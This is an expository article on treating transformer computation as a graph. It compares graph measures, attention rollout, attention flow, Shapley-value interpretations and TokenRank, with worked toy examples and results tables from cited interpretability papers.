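# Transformer information flow as graphs over tokens and neurons, and what graph measures reveal about influential components

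## How a transformer's computation is drawn as a graph

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary by how well it would fit next. It computes a great many intermediate numbers along the way, and reading them one by one explains very little. One way to get an overview is to treat the computation as a graph, where intermediate results are nodes and an arrow, called an edge, runs from each result to any result it feeds into. Researchers can then use tools that network scientists built for studying roads, web pages and friendships. They can add up the paths from an input word to the output, compute the maximum flow (the most that can pass from one node to another when every edge has a limited capacity), count edges, run PageRank (the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages),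 or look for clusters.

A node with a high score on such a measure sometimes matters to what the model does and sometimes doesn't, depending in good part on how researchers draw the graph.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

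Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at one token position the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every block "reads" from it and "writes" to it (their words for a linear projection and an addition). For position $i$ and layer $l$ the two steps are

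$$x_i^{l,A} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{l,A} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{l,A}).$$

The residual stream at any layer is the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added to it. This makes graphs attractive, because a sum can be split into separate contributions. However, the model rescales the vector before each read (layer normalization), and the scale depends on the whole vector. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work that tries to reverse-engineer such models, treats the stream as only approximately additive.

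Attention is the only place where positions exchange information. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the stream. At position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ it can read from. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head then adds $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to position $i$, where $f$ is a fixed linear map belonging to that head. The attention weights determine where the head reads from and $f$ determines what it carries over, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable.

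The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a non-linear function to them and projects the result back down. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses "neuron" only for the hidden units just before that projection. This is the word's usual meaning in work on transformers, though it can refer to almost any single number inside a network.

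After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Unrolling a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits. During the pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If every intermediate result at every layer gets its own node, the computation therefore forms a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path along the arrows returns to its starting node.

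Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, give one of the most literal graphs of a transformer's computation. Each token position has one node for its residual stream after a layer's attention block and another after the whole layer. Attention edges run into the post-attention node from its own position and every earlier one. Residual edges carry the old vector upward, and an MLP edge adds the MLP's output. For ten tokens and 12 layers, the graph has 250 nodes and, with the heads of each layer merged, 1,020 edges. All of these edges are present in every forward pass.

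A transformer can be drawn as a graph in several ways, and the graph's size and meaning depend on what counts as a node. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes in one set of experiments and individual MLP neurons in another. Depending on the model, the first kind of graph has 234 to 1,188 nodes and the second has 229,376 to 350,208. Neither has separate nodes for each token position, so "head 5 in layer 9" refers to that head at every position in the text. Other methods replace the neurons with transcoder features, which are units of a second network that imitates an MLP block and is easier to interpret. A ranking of token representations and a ranking of neurons therefore measure different things, even if the same algorithm produced both.

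Edge weights vary just as much. The simplest is the attention weight, which the model already computes, but an attention weight of 0.9 on a vector that $f$ maps to nearly zero transfers almost nothing. This is common, and a token that receives a lot of attention while passing on little content is called an attention sink. It is frequently the first token in the text. Ferrando and Voita instead weight an edge by how close the vector it adds is to the total it helps form. Li and Subramani use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a component's activation changed. Both weights are attributions, which estimate how much one quantity contributed to another without removing anything.

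Because MLP neurons are nonlinear, there is often no single correct way to divide a neuron's output among its inputs. For example, a neuron might output the amount by which the sum of its inputs exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise. Two inputs of 1 then give an output of 0.5, while either input alone gives 0. Crediting each input with half of the 0.5 is reasonable, but it is a convention, and attribution methods use different ones. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem in attention-only models by holding the attention weights constant and multiplying out the layers, which gives an exact sum with one term for every path from an input token to the logits. The resulting graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did, because its attention weights are fixed.

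Weights from a forward pass describe one prompt, so a graph for a whole task has to combine many prompts. Li and Subramani did this with 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. They kept the top 10% of nodes by estimated effect for each prompt, then built the task's graph from the nodes kept for at least half of the prompts. When the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, the shared graph included a median of 88.6% of the nodes selected for a single prompt. When they were neurons, it included only 3.9%, so a shared neuron graph built this way omits nearly everything the method selected for a typical prompt. Their other attribution method gave 78.4% for heads and MLP blocks and 4.5% for neurons.

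### Possible flow and the flow in one pass

The term "information-flow graph" can mean either a graph of the edges that the architecture permits or a graph with weights from an actual run.

The attention mask determines which edges are permitted. Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets position $i$ attend only to positions 1 through $i$. Some models narrow this to a sliding window over the most recent tokens. Either way, the mask doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so every prompt of a given length has the same graph.

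*Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) uses the attention mask alone to determine which positions can pass information to which. Its matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever information at one position can reach another within a layer. The residual connection puts 1s on the diagonal, because every position keeps its own information. For $L$ layers with the same mask, the Boolean power $A^L$ has a 1 wherever a path exists from an input position to an output position. Li and Guo prove that adding layers never removes a connection and that $A^L$ eventually stops changing. With a causal mask, it stops changing after one layer. With ten tokens and a window of four (the token itself and the three before it), the last position needs three layers to receive information from the first.

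For an ordinary language model, reachability is nearly useless for describing a particular prompt, because every earlier token can reach every later one. The forward pass doesn't remove any edges, since the softmax function, which turns raw attention scores into shares, never outputs an exact zero. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and builds on it. In an unpruned graph, the number of attention edges into a token is its position in the text. All the information about the particular prompt is in the edge weights, or in whatever threshold a researcher uses to remove edges.

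The mask leaves a mark on the weighted graph too. Suppose there are three tokens and every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and whatever came before. After one layer, position 3 has drawn a third from each token. For two layers, multiply the weights along each path and add the paths up. The first token's share of position 3 is now

$$\tfrac13\cdot 1 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13 \approx 0.61,$$

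while the second token has 0.28 and the third 0.11. No words entered into this calculation. The first token gains because later tokens have already mixed it into themselves by the time anything reads from them. Wu and colleagues prove that under a causal mask its share tends to 1 as layers are stacked without limit, and that a sliding window slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Their proof covers a simplified network with one head per layer and with neither MLPs nor residual connections, so it is no forecast for a real model of finite depth. It is still a good reason for suspicion when a method that multiplies attention weights along paths reports that the start of the prompt was important.

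### Scoring the nodes

The standard measures are easiest to follow on a graph small enough to check by hand. This example has inputs a, b and c, intermediate results h and m, and output y. Information travels in the direction of the arrows along six edges: a→h, b→h, c→h, h→m, m→y and c→y.

In-degree is the number of edges that arrive at a node. Node h has three, y has two, and m has one. In a weighted graph, one can add up the weights of those edges instead.

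Path weight is the product of the edge weights along a path. If a→h, h→m and m→y had weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the path from a to y would have weight 0.18. The total influence of one node on another is the sum of the weights of all paths between them. If every edge had weight 1, input c would have a total influence of 2 on y, because it has a direct edge as well as the path through h, while a and b would each have 1. The number of paths grows quickly in a real transformer. With ten tokens and 12 layers under a causal mask, there are 167,960 paths from the first input to the last output, even with heads merged and MLPs ignored. Methods therefore compute the sum by matrix multiplication instead of listing the paths.

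A node's betweenness is the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through it. Node h is on the shortest paths from a to m, a to y, b to m, b to y and c to m, so its betweenness is 5. Node m has a betweenness of 3 because it is on the shortest paths from a, b and h to y. The pair c and y doesn't count toward either node because c has a direct edge to y. Such direct edges are a problem in graphs whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks. The residual stream links every component directly to every later one, so each shortest path is a single edge and unweighted betweenness is zero for every node until some edges are pruned.

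PageRank takes more explaining. Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, a review of its uses outside search engines, derives it from an imaginary surfer who wanders from node to node. With probability $d$, the damping factor, the surfer follows an outgoing edge, choosing among the edges in proportion to their weights. Otherwise the surfer jumps to a node at random. A node's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run:

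$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\left(\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} PR(j)\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j:\,s_j=0} PR(j)\right).$$

$N$ is the number of nodes, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the edge from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is the total weight of the edges leaving $j$. The last sum accounts for dead ends such as y, where the surfer jumps to any node with equal probability. Gleich shows that this correction rescales all the scores by a common factor and doesn't change their order, so we can give a node without incoming edges a score of 1 and state the other scores relative to it. The usual damping factor of 0.85 gives the following.

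| Node | In-degree | Betweenness | PageRank, edges forward | PageRank, edges reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| h | 3 | 5 | 3.13 | 2.21 |
| m | 1 | 3 | 3.66 | 1.43 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 4.53 | 1.00 |

When the edges point forward, the output ranks first and m ranks above h, although m only passes on what h sends, because PageRank's random surfer moves downstream and the score accumulates at the end. This suits web pages, where a link is something like a vote for its target. In a graph of information flow, the more interesting nodes are usually those that later nodes draw on, and to rank them highly, the surfer has to walk backward from the output. With every edge reversed, h ranks first, followed by c. A paper that reports PageRank scores on a transformer without giving the direction of its edges therefore leaves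 the measure incompletely defined.

The ranking also depends on the damping factor $d$. *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) studies how two nodes can swap ranks when $d$ changes, and this happens even in the toy graph. With forward edges, m ranks above h only when $d$ is above 0.6. At $d = 0.4$, the top three nodes are h (2.00), y (1.92) and m (1.80), so the top-ranked node changes too.

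A community is a group of nodes with more edges among themselves than a baseline, or null model, predicts. The null model is often a random graph in which each node keeps its original number of edges. If we ignore the arrows and split the six nodes into {a, b, h} and {c, m, y}, four of the six edges fall inside a group, while the null model predicts three. This excess is small, and the split separates c from a node it feeds directly. Spectral clustering is one of several algorithms for finding groups. As Abbahaddou (2025) describes it in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, it computes the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, keeps as many eigenvectors as there are groups to find, and clusters the nodes by their coordinates in those eigenvectors. The user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm returns that many whether or not the graph has them.

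### Ablation and patching

None of these scores involves touching the model. To find out whether a node matters, researchers intervene on it and look at the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Li and Subramani set the activations of the chosen components to zero and measure how far accuracy falls. Others substitute an average value, and the choice of replacement value can change the result. Removing any sizeable part of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani also ablate a random set with the same number and types of components, and attribute to the chosen set only the difference between the two drops in accuracy.

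Patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another prompt. A common example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a capable model continues with "Mary". A contrasting prompt uses three different names. A researcher runs the original prompt but inserts one head's activation from the contrasting prompt. If the logit for "Mary" drops, that head's original activation carried information that depended on the repeated name. The test misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. Testing exactly takes one more forward pass for every component, which is practical for 234 components but very slow for 350,000 neurons. Attribution and graph scores are appealing largely because they don't need a separate pass for each component.

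Suppose each input in the six-node graph has the value 1 and every later node adds up the values it receives, so that h is 3, m is 3 and y is 4. Ablating h lowers y to 1, which comes directly from c. Patching h with its value from a run in which a was 0 lowers y to 3. Node h has a large effect on y, as its in-degree and betweenness would suggest.

If we now multiply whatever h sends to m by zero, the output y is 1 with or without h. But the scores from the unweighted graph don't change, and h is still first or close to first in three of the four rankings.

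Weighting the edges fixes only part of this problem. If the edge h→m has weight zero, the betweenness of h falls from 5 to 0, and its reversed PageRank falls to 1.00, tying it with y for the lowest score. But its in-degree is still 3, because its incoming edges are unchanged. Its forward PageRank also stays at 3.13, while m and y drop to 1.00 and 2.28 because they no longer receive score through h. As a result, h moves up to first place in forward PageRank even though it has no effect on the output.

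## Tracing input tokens through attention with rollout and maximum flow

A transformer computes attention weights on every forward pass, so listing the tokens with the largest weights as an explanation for a prediction takes little extra computation. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) summarizes a 2019 dispute about whether such a list explains anything. Jain and Wallace objected that attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, and that the same outcome can have different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights still have some use.

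Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, accepted that attention isn't an explanation in itself and proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention weights back through the layers to the input tokens. In the first layer, an attention weight on position 2 is a weight on the second token, but by the sixth layer the vector at that position contains information from many other tokens, so the weight no longer applies to the second token alone. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use both methods as baselines.

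### Building the graph

Both methods use a graph with one node for each token position at each layer. The edges are attention weights averaged over a layer's heads, plus a residual edge that links each position to itself one layer up. To give the residual edge a weight, Abnar and Zuidema start from the attention block's update. Let $V_l$ hold one vector per position, and let row $i$ of $W$ hold the attention weights with which position $i$ reads from every position. Then

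$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W+I)V_l,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every row of $W$ sums to 1, so every row of $W+I$ sums to 2. Dividing by 2 turns the rows back into shares:

$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I.$$

This simplifies the model's computation by leaving out each head's linear map $f$, so the old vector and the attention output always count equally, even when the attention output is tiny.

Rollout treats each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. A token's score is the sum of the path weights from that token to the chosen position, which is an entry in the product of all $L$ layers' matrices:

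$$\tilde A = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

Each row of $\tilde A$ sums to 1, so rollout divides a position's final vector into shares that belong to the input tokens.

Attention flow treats the same entries as capacities. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, so its weight is the minimum along the path instead of the product. Paths that share an edge also share its capacity, so adding up the minima can overestimate the total flow. Attention flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, run once for each input token.

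For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say that running time is proportional to $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for attention flow. By these figures, doubling the prompt length multiplies the time by 4 for rollout and by 16 for attention flow. The rollout figure fits a single output position, while computing all positions together with ordinary matrix multiplication takes about $dn^3$ steps. On a ten-word sentence, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, measured 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.3 seconds for their version of attention flow.

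### A three-token example

Consider a model with a causal mask, three tokens, and two layers with identical attention weights:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.4&0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three paths connect token 1 to the last token's final vector, one through each position in the middle. Rollout multiplies the two weights on each path and adds the products, which gives $0.2\cdot1 + 0.2\cdot0.25 + 0.6\cdot0.2 = 0.37$. Attention flow adds the smaller weight from each path, which gives $0.2+0.2+0.2=0.6$. The minima can be added here because no two of these paths share an edge.

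| Scores for the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in each layer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rollout, 2 layers | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Attention flow, 2 layers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rollout, 12 layers | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Attention flow, 12 layers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The last token attends equally to tokens 1 and 2, but both methods rank token 1 higher because position 2 already contains some information from token 1. The methods are meant to capture this kind of indirect transfer. Token 3 scores high despite its low attention weight because of the residual edge.

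Unlike rollout scores, flow scores are not shares of a total, because each token's flow is calculated separately using the network's full capacity. The two-layer flow scores therefore add up to 1.6, even though the edges between the last token's final node and the layer below have a total capacity of only 1.

### The bias toward the first token

With 12 layers, rollout gives almost everything to token 1. A token's rollout share is the probability that a random walk ends at its position after starting at the top layer and choosing each step down with the probabilities in $A$. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) in every layer, and a walk that reaches it stays there (it is an absorbing state). Every other position has some chance of stepping to position 1 at each layer, so a long enough walk almost certainly ends there. In the example, token 3's share after $L$ layers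 is $0.6^L$ and token 2's is $\tfrac43(0.75^L-0.6^L)$. Both shrink to zero as $L$ grows, and token 1 gets the rest.

Attention flow doesn't collapse this way, because a path's capacity doesn't shrink with every edge. But with four or more layers, it gives scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which only rank the tokens by position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on encoders, which have no causal mask. They warned that in a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, both methods would favor the first tokens, and they recommended normalizing for the range of positions each token can attend to. Wu and colleagues later proved that attention without a residual path collapses onto token 1. Their bound on token $j$'s share after $t$ layers is proportional to $(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t$ for a small positive $\epsilon$, so the bound falls fastest for the latest tokens.

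Positional encodings that favor nearby tokens counteract this bias. Wu and colleagues analyze one that subtracts $m$ from a token's raw attention score for each position of distance. After $t$ layers, the most influential token is roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m=0.5$, that is about 18 positions after 12 layers and 74 after 48. The most influential token therefore still moves toward the start of the prompt as depth increases.

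The residual edge slows the collapse too, but a fixed share of 0.5 doesn't prevent it. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) replace the 0.5 with an attention share $\lambda_t$ for each layer, so that $A_t = (1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_t W_t$. They assume, among other things, that the model's weights stay bounded, which keeps every permitted attention weight above some minimum. They prove that rollout collapses onto token 1 if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit as layers are added. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some weight. A fixed share of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum at every layer, so rollout collapses.

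A real model has a finite number of layers, so the practical question is how far off the 0.5 is. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the attention share in ten pretrained decoders with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, using the sizes of the vectors involved:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X_t\|+\|\mathrm{Attn}_t\|-\|X_{t-1}\|}{2\|X_t\|}.$$

$X_{t-1}$ is the residual stream before the attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}_t$ is the block's output, and $X_t$ is their sum. If $X_{t-1}$ has size 10 and the block adds a vector of size 2 in the same direction, $\lambda_t$ is $(12+2-10)/24$, or about 0.17.

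They used gradients to measure how strongly each position influenced the next-token prediction, averaged over many prompts of 256 tokens. The profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with the most influence at the two ends of the prompt. They then measured the average distance that each version of rollout's weight would have to move to match these profiles, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance was 0.62 without a residual path, 0.60 with the fixed half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. When they blanked out tokens instead of using gradients, the distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10.

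For these models, then, using a fixed share of 0.5 was hardly better than ignoring the residual stream. The results varied more with 2,048-token prompts. The fixed share was nearly as good as the measured shares for a 30-layer version of BLOOM (0.15 against 0.14) but much worse for a 64-layer version of Qwen2.5 (0.74 against 0.06).

These averages by position don't show how well rollout ranks the words in a particular prompt. For five of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the words' effect on the attention weights, and for the other five they used edge weights that include what each head carries over. They also tested the corrected rollout by multiplying the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. Rollout predicted the right direction of change at both ends of the prompt in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish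 from zero.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, extended attention flow to decoders and tried to correct for position. They wanted every token to have the same score if all edges had equal capacity, so they divided the flow from token $m$ to the prediction at position $n$ by $1+(N-(n-m))-m$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. But $m$ cancels, leaving $1+N-n$. As printed, the correction is therefore the same for every input token and can't change their ranking.

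Metzger and colleagues found that the first token had the highest flow regardless of the input, both in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations. They suggest that attending heavily to the first token may help DialoGPT because many Reddit messages are very short. This may be part of the reason, but the causal mask favors the first token whatever the training data, and that token is often an attention sink.

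### Comparison with token removal

For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. It predicts from the final vector of a special classification token, so Abnar and Zuidema scored each input token with respect to that vector.

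"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word placeholder in 2,000 test sentences and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. It then compared these changes with the attention scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. It also compared the scores with input gradients, which estimate how much the output would respond to a small change in a token's vector.

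| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, layer 1, token removal | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Small encoder, layer 3, token removal | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Small encoder, layer 6, token removal | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Small encoder, layer 6, input gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, layer 6, input gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

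At layer 6, tracing attention weights back to the input more than doubles their correlation with token removal. However, raw attention in layer 1 has a correlation of 0.69, so using the first layer's weights would have worked about as well. Tracing also has a smaller advantage over raw attention when both are compared with gradients instead of token removal.

The result is much weaker for DistilBERT, a compact version of the encoder BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. None of the three scores correlated much with its gradients. The test used only 100 sentences, and the correlations varied by about 0.2 from sentence to sentence, far more than they differed between methods.

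Abnar and Zuidema consider attention flow the more reliable of their two methods. Attention flow tends to spread the score over a group of tokens, whereas rollout concentrates it on fewer. In their two example sentences where BERT had to fill in "his" or "her", attention flow was consistent with the model's choice both times and rollout only once, but two examples are too few to show which method is more reliable.

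### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Scoring tokens by removing them one at a time can miss important ones. If two tokens carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, handles this case by considering every combination of tokens.

The tokens are players in a game, and a payoff function assigns a number to every set of players. Suppose the players join one by one in some order, and each is credited with the change in payoff when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. If either of two tokens alone is enough for the full payoff of 1, each gets 0.5. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the whole payoff that gives nothing to players that never contribute, treats interchangeable players equally, and gives each player the sum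 of its separate values when the payoffs of two games are added.

Exact Shapley values usually take too long to compute, because with $n$ tokens there are $2^n$ sets to consider. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that attention flows are Shapley values was attractive because a maximum flow takes much less computation. They prove it for one particular game, in which the players are nodes in the same layer. A single maximum flow for the whole graph is fixed, and the payoff of a set of nodes is the part of that flow that passes through them. Adding a node to any set then raises the payoff by exactly that node's flow, so its flow is also its Shapley value.

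This result is weaker than it may seem, because a set's payoff in this game is just the sum of its members' scores, and any list of scores consists of Shapley values for a game defined that way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values unless every token gets equal attention. But they assume there that the attention paid to an absent token goes to the remaining ones, while in their proof for attention flow they recalculate nothing. Without this recalculation, rollout scores would also be Shapley values. The payoff is an amount of attention, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct.

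Metzger and colleagues show that a token's flow may not equal its Shapley value if the maximum flow is recalculated for each set of tokens. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third node, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone delivers 0.5, and both together also deliver 0.5, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But a maximum-flow algorithm may send the full 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other. To avoid this, Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a set's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that these flows are then Shapley values "trivially".

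### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that a graph can have many maximum flows. They built each attention graph in two equivalent ways, one with all the edges reversed. Both versions gave the same total flow, but the scores of individual tokens differed for every sentence they tried. This affects methods that read all the token scores from a single flow, but not Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, because each of those is the size of a separate maximum flow, which is unique.

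Generalized Attention Flow makes the single flow unique by adding a penalty. If $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$ and $u_e$ is its capacity, the method minimizes

$$-F-\mu\sum_e\big[\log f_e+\log(u_e-f_e)\big]$$

for a small positive $\mu$. The penalty becomes infinite as an edge approaches either zero flow or its full capacity, and the whole expression has exactly one minimum. In the example with two tokens, each now gets about 0.25. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but for the same game as before, in which the payoffs simply add up.

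They also change the capacities. Their most successful variant, AGF, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads. An edge gets a high capacity if its attention weight is large and increasing that weight would raise the output. The capacities have no separate term for the residual stream.

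Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the scores with BERT models for five text classification datasets. They masked the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall means the method found tokens the prediction depended on. "Best other" in the table is the highest result among nine other methods, most of which use gradients or propagate relevance scores back through the network.

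| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow | AGF | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 | 0.371 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 | 0.393 |

AGF has the best result on every dataset except Yelp, though its lead on Amazon and AG News is only 0.005. The improvement over attention flow probably comes from the gradients rather than the penalty, since both variants appear to use the same solver. Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, whereas Abnar and Zuidema found the opposite at the top layer of their small encoder.

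The outcome also depends on the measure. On AG News, rollout caused the smallest fall in probability of all 14 methods. But when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured how well the model classified the masked texts, rollout led to the second-lowest F1 score (which combines precision and recall), at 0.61, compared with 0.64 for AGF.

### What attention-only graphs leave out

Rollout and attention flow ignore value vectors, the transformed vectors that a head moves between tokens, so an attention sink can get a high score. Later methods include value vectors in their edge weights.

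Rollout and attention flow also leave out the MLP blocks. An MLP can amplify, erase or transform the information at a position before the next layer receives it, but both methods pass it on unchanged. Metzger and colleagues count this among the main limitations of their approach. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave out MLPs, yet their corrected rollout closely matched the average influence of each position. Matching influence within a single prompt is harder, because an MLP may respond strongly to one particular word.

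Neither method can represent the sign of a contribution. Attention weights are never negative, so a word that makes the prediction less likely gets a positive score, just like a word that makes it more likely. If one head adds a vector to the residual stream and another adds its opposite, the two cancel in the model, but both heads' attention weights still count toward the edge. AGF uses signed gradients but sets the negative values to zero, which discards the evidence against the prediction.

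Attention flow sometimes picks out the relevant tokens. Metzger and colleagues trained a small transformer to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. For "b or (a and not a)", where the value of a makes no difference, the part in parentheses had low flow whether it came first or last.

Metzger and colleagues also describe a case where attention flow missed the decisive token. A sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative and 0.01 of being positive. Adding a smiling emoji changed these to 0.10 and 0.59, but "killer" still had the highest flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji's flow was low. When they analyzed the heads separately, they found that some had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, which averaging over all heads had hidden.

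## Ranking tokens by a random walk over attention

Rollout amounts to a random walk down through the layers, with a different attention matrix at each step. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the same matrix from a single layer repeatedly. The nodes are tokens, and each attention weight is the probability of stepping from a token to one it attends to.

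One step from token $i$ gives row $i$ of the matrix. One step from a randomly chosen token gives the average attention that each token receives, which is a common way to rank tokens. A second step also counts the tokens that those tokens attend to. If the walk continues, the probabilities usually settle down, and the result is TokenRank, a vector $\pi$ that one more step leaves unchanged:

$$\pi = \pi A.$$

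Here is a small example without a causal mask:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\\0.1&0.6&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention received | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| TokenRank, incoming | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| TokenRank, outgoing | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Token 2 receives the most attention directly, but it gives 0.8 of its own attention to token 3, which therefore overtakes it.

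The incoming version follows attention from each token to the tokens it reads from, against the flow of information, so heavily used sources score highest. For the outgoing version, Erel and colleagues rescale each column to sum to 1 and transpose the matrix. The walk then goes from each token to its readers, and tokens that do a lot of the reading score highest. In the example, this completely reverses the ranking.

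A single transformer layer does not perform the walk's second step. The layer updates all positions at once, so when token 1 attends to token 2, it gets token 2's vector from before the layer, which lacks whatever token 2 gets from token 3 in this layer. That information can reach token 1 in the next layer at the earliest, and the next layer has different attention weights. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention only has direct effects. They use repeated steps mainly to find groups of tokens that attend to one another. The walk tends to stay within these groups, while scattered attention averages out.

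### Why the walk needs random jumps

A finite chain always has at least one stationary vector, but it can have several. This happens when two groups of tokens never attend to each other, and the result then depends on where the walk starts. The walk can also fail to settle, for example by alternating forever between two tokens that attend only to each other. Erel and colleagues prevent both problems with the PageRank adjustment, which sometimes sends the walk to a random token. The walk can then move from any token to any other in one step, which guarantees a single stationary vector that it approaches from any start.

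This adjustment is needed because tiny softmax weights can round to zero and masks create exact zeros. In exact arithmetic, an unmasked softmax wouldn't need it, since all its weights are positive. A causal mask also makes the unadjusted ranking useless, because the first token is an absorbing state and gets a score of 1. For the three-token causal matrix from the rollout example, a damping factor of 0.85 changes the scores from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, so most of the bias toward the first token remains.

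The residual connection matters less here than for rollout. Averaging $A$ with the identity matrix slows the unadjusted walk but leaves its stationary vector unchanged.

### Results on image models

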